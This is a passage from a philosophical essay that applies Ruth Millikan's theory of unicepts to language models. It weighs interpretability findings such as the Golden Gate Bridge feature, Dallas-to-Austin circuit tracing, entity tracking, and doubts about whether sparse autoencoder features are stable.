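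Showing that success depends on a match with the world is harder, because countries and capitals also appear together in text. Williams suggests using cases where the facts and the word patterns differ. Writers may well mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's internal geometry to fit either the real capitals or the word patterns, and see which adjustment improves its performance more. Better performance would mean more probable words for a model trained only on text, and truer answers for one fine-tuned for accuracy.

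A 2023 experiment came fairly close to this. Chen and colleagues found directions in two models' activity that corresponded to latitude and longitude. When they shifted the activity for a city away from its correct position, the models got much worse at naming the city's country. But Williams notes that Chen and colleagues did not test a rival map based on word patterns. They also scored the answers for truth, although both models had learned only to predict text.

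Such a model could still represent real capitals as a step towards predicting words. Williams gives the example of a text by someone who is bad at geography. One way to continue it convincingly would be to start from the right capital and then give a wrong one.

### What Millikan's theory adds

Coelho Mollo and Millière cite *Beyond Concepts* for one of the main current theories of representation, but the application of unitrackers to language models that follows is neither theirs nor Millikan's.

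Millikan's account of language removes the octopus's first difficulty, that it had only signals to work with. A unitracker can consist of recognising a name, such as "molybdenum", because other people's talk carries what she calls natural information. A sign carries natural information when it corresponds to a fact through a correlation that is not accidental and that some creature could use. The correlation can be local: in a wood where only quail leave tracks of a certain shape, the tracks carry information about quail, even if pheasants leave identical tracks in the next wood. True sentences carry natural information in the same way when speakers know what they are talking about, but a false sentence carries none about the supposed fact it states.

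This also helps with Williams's doubt about indirect links. The word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby, because people talk about absent, past and imaginary coconuts. But on Millikan's account, the true sentence "There were coconuts on the beach yesterday" carries information about yesterday's beach wherever anyone says it.

Millikan treats understanding speech as a form of perception. Someone who hears a friend say that it is raining learns about the rain much as she would by hearing it on the roof, usually without first thinking about the sound and drawing a conclusion from it. If this is right, a mechanism in a language model that treats "Warsaw", "Warszawa" and "the Polish capital" as signs of one thing could in principle be a unitracker for the city, even though it receives only text.

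But people have a capacity for learning from talk, and that capacity has lasted because what others told them was true often enough to be useful. Training on text rewards the correct prediction of falsehoods just as much. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of the relevant sentences say that Australia's capital is Canberra and 20% say that it is Sydney. If the model gives Canberra a probability of *p* and Sydney the rest, its average penalty in training is

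−0.8 log *p* − 0.2 log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *p* = 0.8. Certainty about Canberra would make the penalty infinite. With more context the model can do better, perhaps by predicting "Canberra" in an encyclopedia and "Sydney" in a careless forum post, but its aim is still to match what each writer would say.

In Millikan's theory, the general function of imprinting gives a particular duckling's unitracker its target. The general function of training on text is to improve predictions, so the mechanisms it produces would by default have the function of tracking patterns in text. A mechanism would be an exception if it improved predictions by keeping track of the things the text is about. Williams's proposed experiment could help find such exceptions, so its result would also matter to Millikan's theory.

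Fine-tuning for accuracy looks more like the case of the rat, for which sweetness stands in for calories. A rater's approval may stand in for truth in the same way, if developers use ratings because raters can usually recognise accurate answers, and if they would change the method were the answers to become unreliable. Training could then be selecting for truth even though, as Cojocariu says, raters judge by their own beliefs. This holds only where developers want accuracy. Raters also reward answers for being pleasant, and in those cases training may be selecting only for approval.

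The comparison relies partly on what developers intend, but Millikan can accept that, because she allows in her 1984 book that makers' intentions can give artefacts functions. Her view is therefore fairly close to the proposal about deployment functions, at least as it applies to designers. She would find it harder to accept that a new user could change what a model's existing states are about just by using the model differently.

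Even if fine-tuning selects for truth, it rewards whole answers and does not assign a target to each feature. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model might track aspects of the world that matter for prediction or reward but correspond to no human concept. A feature that researchers label "Warsaw" could have some other target that usually turns up in the same passages as Warsaw.

Language models differ most clearly from Millikan's human thinkers in how they improve. Millikan's jeweller learns from conflicts among her own judgements. When a model is trained on text, its guess is always compared with the correct next word, and a conflict between two sources is just another pattern to predict. Fine-tuning adds a reward from outside. A model trained in these ways could still have unitrackers, because Millikan allows that a rat can learn to recognise things through reward alone. A chatbot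 can also notice during a conversation that two of its answers conflict, and correct one. But its weights normally stay the same, so it will be no better at recognising the same thing next time unless developers use the conversation for further training.

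## Do features follow one thing across varied evidence?

Millikan's book contains no test for finding unicepts in a machine. Its definitions suggest three questions, but applying them to language models goes beyond the book, and she might not accept them as tests. Does a single element inside the model respond to the same thing through different evidence (tracking)? Does the model keep information as being about that thing and use it in inference (storage)? Did training keep the element because it does this work (selection)? Edge detectors in human vision would pass on tracking and selection but fail on storage, so a feature's reliable response to one thing is only weak evidence of a unicept.

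### One bridge in many forms

The best-known candidate is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activity from the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature became active when the bridge came up in English, Japanese, Chinese or Greek. It also responded to images of the bridge, although the autoencoders had learned from text alone. An image of the bridge and a Japanese sentence about it have about as little in common physically as the sight of a lion and its roar, so this is the kind of varied evidence Millikan has in mind.

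A feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge might respond to any famous bridge. Templeton and colleagues therefore checked what activated it most strongly and found only the Golden Gate Bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the feature is active. How much this matters depends on whether later layers use the feature's weak activity. Models seem to pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap and activity along one causes weak activity along others. If later layers ignore this weak activity, it is harmless. If they use it, then on Millikan's theory the feature either makes frequent mistakes or has a broader target than its label suggests.

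Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked at tracking across languages. They asked a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three versions. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language the question used. They also compared paragraphs with their translations. If *A* is the set of features active in a paragraph and *B* the set active in its translation, then

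overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

Some features respond to varied inputs without following one thing. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, mention one in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. Lindsey and colleagues found another that helps add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It is active in plain sums, in tables of astronomical measurements, and in citations, where the model works out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. The feature generalises impressively, but there is no individual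 or kind for it to gather information about.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". It might have memorised the answer, or it might have first identified the state as Texas. To find out, they replaced part of the model with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and traced how these affected each other. In the replacement, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The features for Dallas also contributed to "Austin" more directly.

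They then intervened in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model continue with something other than a capital. They also suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento".

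This resembles the inference about Bill, Sam and Tom, with Texas in Sam's place. The model gets to Texas from the fact that Dallas is in it, then to Austin from the fact that Austin is its capital. Replacing Texas with California at the middle step changes the answer as one would expect if the model had stored the second fact under Texas. The researchers grouped the "Texas" features by hand, but they did so before they measured the effects of intervening. Using a group is compatible with Millikan's account, since she compares a unicept to a nest of leads.

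The bridge feature gives cruder evidence. When researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange colour, towers and suspension cables. Activating one direction thus led the model to state several facts about the bridge, though at a strength that never occurs in normal use.

A unicept also has to last when nobody is thinking about its target. A feature's activity comes and goes with the text, so the closest counterpart to a unicept would be its direction together with the weights that connect that direction to others. These connections are hard to trace. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes.

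### Following a key through a story

The model had learned about Texas in training. People can also start a unicept for something they have only just heard of, and an experiment in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) comes close to testing this. Drożdż and Heilbron wrote short stories in which someone tidies a room and moves objects between boxes, bags and drawers. They asked 48 people where an object ended up. For the models, they mainly compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect continuation, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

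People chose the right continuation 79% of the time. In the Pythia family of language models, accuracy rose from 54% for the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 90% for the largest (12 billion). The model with 410 million parameters performed at the human level. When people had to recall the location themselves, their accuracy fell from 87% in the simplest stories to 65% in the most complex ones they read. Two much larger models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, stayed close to perfect throughout.

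Drożdż and Heilbron then replaced the objects with invented ones, such as a "kel" or a "pothlard". Accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. A model can't have learned from its training text where pothlards usually go, so it must have relied on the story's information about this one.

The published examples don't show whether it was following the pothlard or the word "pothlard". Every object in a story has a different name, so finding the last place connected with the name would be enough. An experiment on a more artificial task suggests that some models do rely on words in this way. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, described seven boxes and their contents, listed some changes, and asked what one of the boxes contained. They trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the activity of a 13-billion-parameter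 model. The classifiers could tell with nearly 90% accuracy whether each object in the text was in the box in question, but they were less than 30% accurate at identifying which box each object was in, with chance at about 12%. The model apparently kept no running record of the boxes and collected the relevant facts only when the question came.

That alone need not disqualify it, because Millikan writes that activating a unicept may assemble different information on different occasions. The problem is how the model handled removals. Tang and colleagues found that it marked the removed object's name in a way that made the object a less likely answer for every box. They predicted that this would cause mistakes when two boxes contained objects with the same name, and it did. When Box 0 and Box 3 each held a pill, removing the first pill also made the second disappear from the answer in 56% of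 cases. A 70-billion-parameter model made the same mistake in 27% of cases. Erasing the mark brought the missing pill back in nearly three quarters of the failed cases for both models.

The models treated two pills as one because the pills had the same name, much as someone might take Tweedledee and Tweedledum for one man. In Millikan's terms, the models' notion of the pill was equivocal, at least for the length of the text.

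### What training adds

A label can fit a feature well and still mislead us about what the feature is for. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on versions of the same models with random weights, which had learned nothing. For a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the right words were highlighted in other passages. In many settings, and especially with larger networks, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The descriptions did little better than chance in a control that used the trained model but replaced each word's usual list of numbers with a new random list every time the word appeared.

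The features differed in a subtler way. If a fraction *p*ᵢ of a feature's total activity falls on word piece *i*, the spread of that activity is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

A feature that responds to a single word piece has *H* = 0, and one that responds to many different pieces has a higher *H*. In trained models, *H* increased from layer to layer. In the random networks, it was usually lower and did not grow, because their features kept responding to one or a few word pieces.

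Like Swampman, the random networks have inner states that look meaningful to an observer although no history has given them a function. The comparison is limited because Swampman could do whatever Davidson could, whereas a random network can't even predict text. Still, it shows that a convincing label for a feature isn't evidence that training selected it. Features that unite many different words and appear only after training are better candidates for having a function, because whatever produced them was useful during training. They might still be by-products of something else that was useful, so it helps to know that later steps depend on them, as in the Texas experiment. Even then, philosophers disagree about whether training selects for following Texas or for following text about Texas.

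### One fact in two languages

The ancients had two unicepts for Venus, and something similar can happen in a model that learns facts in two languages. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained very small models, with about two million adjustable values, on thousands of invented facts about where and when people were born and died. Each fact appeared in one of two artificial languages or in both. The names of people and cities were the same in both languages.

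All the models learned to recall facts almost perfectly in the language they had read them in. When asked in the other language, some models were right only 40% of the time, while others were always right. One model transferred years perfectly but not cities. The difference depended on whether a model had developed a representation common to both languages early in training. The researchers measured this by dividing the similarity of a fact's representations across languages by their similarity within one language. This score had a 0.97 correlation with accuracy across languages.

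Models tended to keep the languages separate when a text's language was easy to identify and helped predict the answer. For example, if Greek texts mention more people born in Athens, the language is a clue to a person's birthplace. Blum and colleagues removed such clues by adding new facts until every city and year was equally common in both languages. Transfer between the languages improved, even though no additional fact appeared in both.

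This redundancy is unusual because the training text used a single name for each person. An astronomer who called the planet "Venus" both morning and evening would be unlikely to mistake it for two bodies, as the ancients did. Yet the models stored information about the same person separately depending on the language of the sentence. Millikan counts redundancy as a failure, but keeping the languages apart can help a model predict text early in training. The drawback appears only when someone asks about a person in a different language from the one in which the model learned the information.

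### Are features the model's own units?

An autoencoder is trained separately from the model and may divide the model's activity in ways that the model does not, a possibility that most of the evidence so far does not address. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with the same data, varying only the random starting values. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, but only 30% were shared. They conclude that a set of features is a useful way to break up the activity rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

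*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a related doubt by comparing ordinary autoencoders with ones in which part of the network keeps its random starting values. When that part was the decoder, which contains the directions *d*, the autoencoder captured only 27% of the variation in activity, compared with 81% for a fully trained one. Yet its best single features still identified chosen properties with 71% accuracy, compared with 77% for the fully trained one. The more recent *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

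Training an autoencoder to keep as few features active as possible produces some odd features. Grindrod (2026) describes two cases in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. An autoencoder that has a feature for the name "Lily" may learn another for women's names other than "Lily", so that only one of the two needs to be active at a time. A larger autoencoder may replace separate features for red, blue, circle and square with features for red circles, blue squares and so on. Neither result shows that the model itself treats Lily as an exception or stores red and blue circles separately.

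A feature labelled "Texas" is a starting point for finding out whether a model has a unicept for Texas. The unicept would be whatever the model uses to recognise Texas and connect facts about it, which could be one direction or a large group of them. Interventions in the original model are better evidence of this than a list of features. Models may also have no such units at all. Beckmann and Queloz call superposition, the idea that models store more features than they have dimensions, a working hypothesis like caloric. If superposition also turns out not to exist, the researchers' unicept for it will be empty, meaning that it tracks nothing real.

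### Concepts, networks and alien contents

Beckmann and Queloz take a fairly generous view of these findings. They write that features let a model "same-track" things, citing *Beyond Concepts* for the term. In their account, a feature gives a model something like conceptual understanding, because it connects the different ways a thing can turn up. A second level of understanding is knowing facts, for instance that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and a third is finding a compact principle that replaces many memorised facts. They add that models also use cruder methods.

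If features were unicepts, the first two levels would be hard to separate. A feature that only recognised Michael Jordan would be a tracking mechanism. It would become part of a unicept by linking him to basketball and whatever else the model had learned about him, so knowledge of facts could not be a separate second stage. Beckmann and Queloz would also have to ask what a feature has the function of following, instead of how closely it resembles the human concept of a thing.

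Grindrod has argued that language models support holism, the view that words get their meanings from their relations to other words. In a model, words with similar meanings lie close together, and these distances seem to determine what the words mean. Features threaten this picture because they might be basic components of meaning. For example, "king" might combine *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, and its distance from "queen" would then follow from those components.

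Grindrod replies that features are not parts of a model's meaning just because its activity can be rebuilt from them. Someone could print each English word on its own sheet of paper, cut each sheet into ten strips and rebuild many words from the same strips, without learning anything about what the words mean. The features he inspects also don't look like basic ingredients of meaning. A random sample from one model includes features for roofs, air conditioning systems and pilots' credentials. In a sentence from *Moby Dick*, the most active feature on the word "growing" is one for forms of "grow". He concludes that features belong alongside words in the network of related meanings, provided that one can count them. There should be no endless series of further meanings between *salt* and *air conditioning systems*, even though the space between the two features' directions is continuous.

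Millikan could accept most of this, since she also denies that people think about kings by combining simpler meanings. But if features were unicepts, their neighbours would not determine what they are about. For Grindrod, the more nearest neighbours a word shares across two models, the more similarly the models capture its meaning. On Millikan's theory, the word "Texas" could have quite different neighbours in two models and still be about Texas in both, just as Helen Keller and her readers could both think about clouds. Grindrod's network would then describe how a model organises information, and something outside the network would have to determine reference.

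Coelho Mollo and Millière call contents that match no human concept "alien", and think a model's contents may be partly or even wholly alien because training rewards such different things from human life. If we compare the model's contents with shared concepts, any mismatch looks like a failure to think about what people think about. But if the model's states were unicepts, an unfamiliar way of recognising Warsaw and an odd collection of facts about it would not make the content alien, because both already differ between people's unicepts of the same thing. The word "alien" would then have to be reserved for states with unfamiliar targets. Some of those targets might be real kinds that people have not noticed, in which case what the model learned from some members should hold for new ones, and people could learn to recognise the kind too. Others might be arbitrary classes, like the class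 of red triangular things, that the model groups together only because doing so once helped it predict a word.
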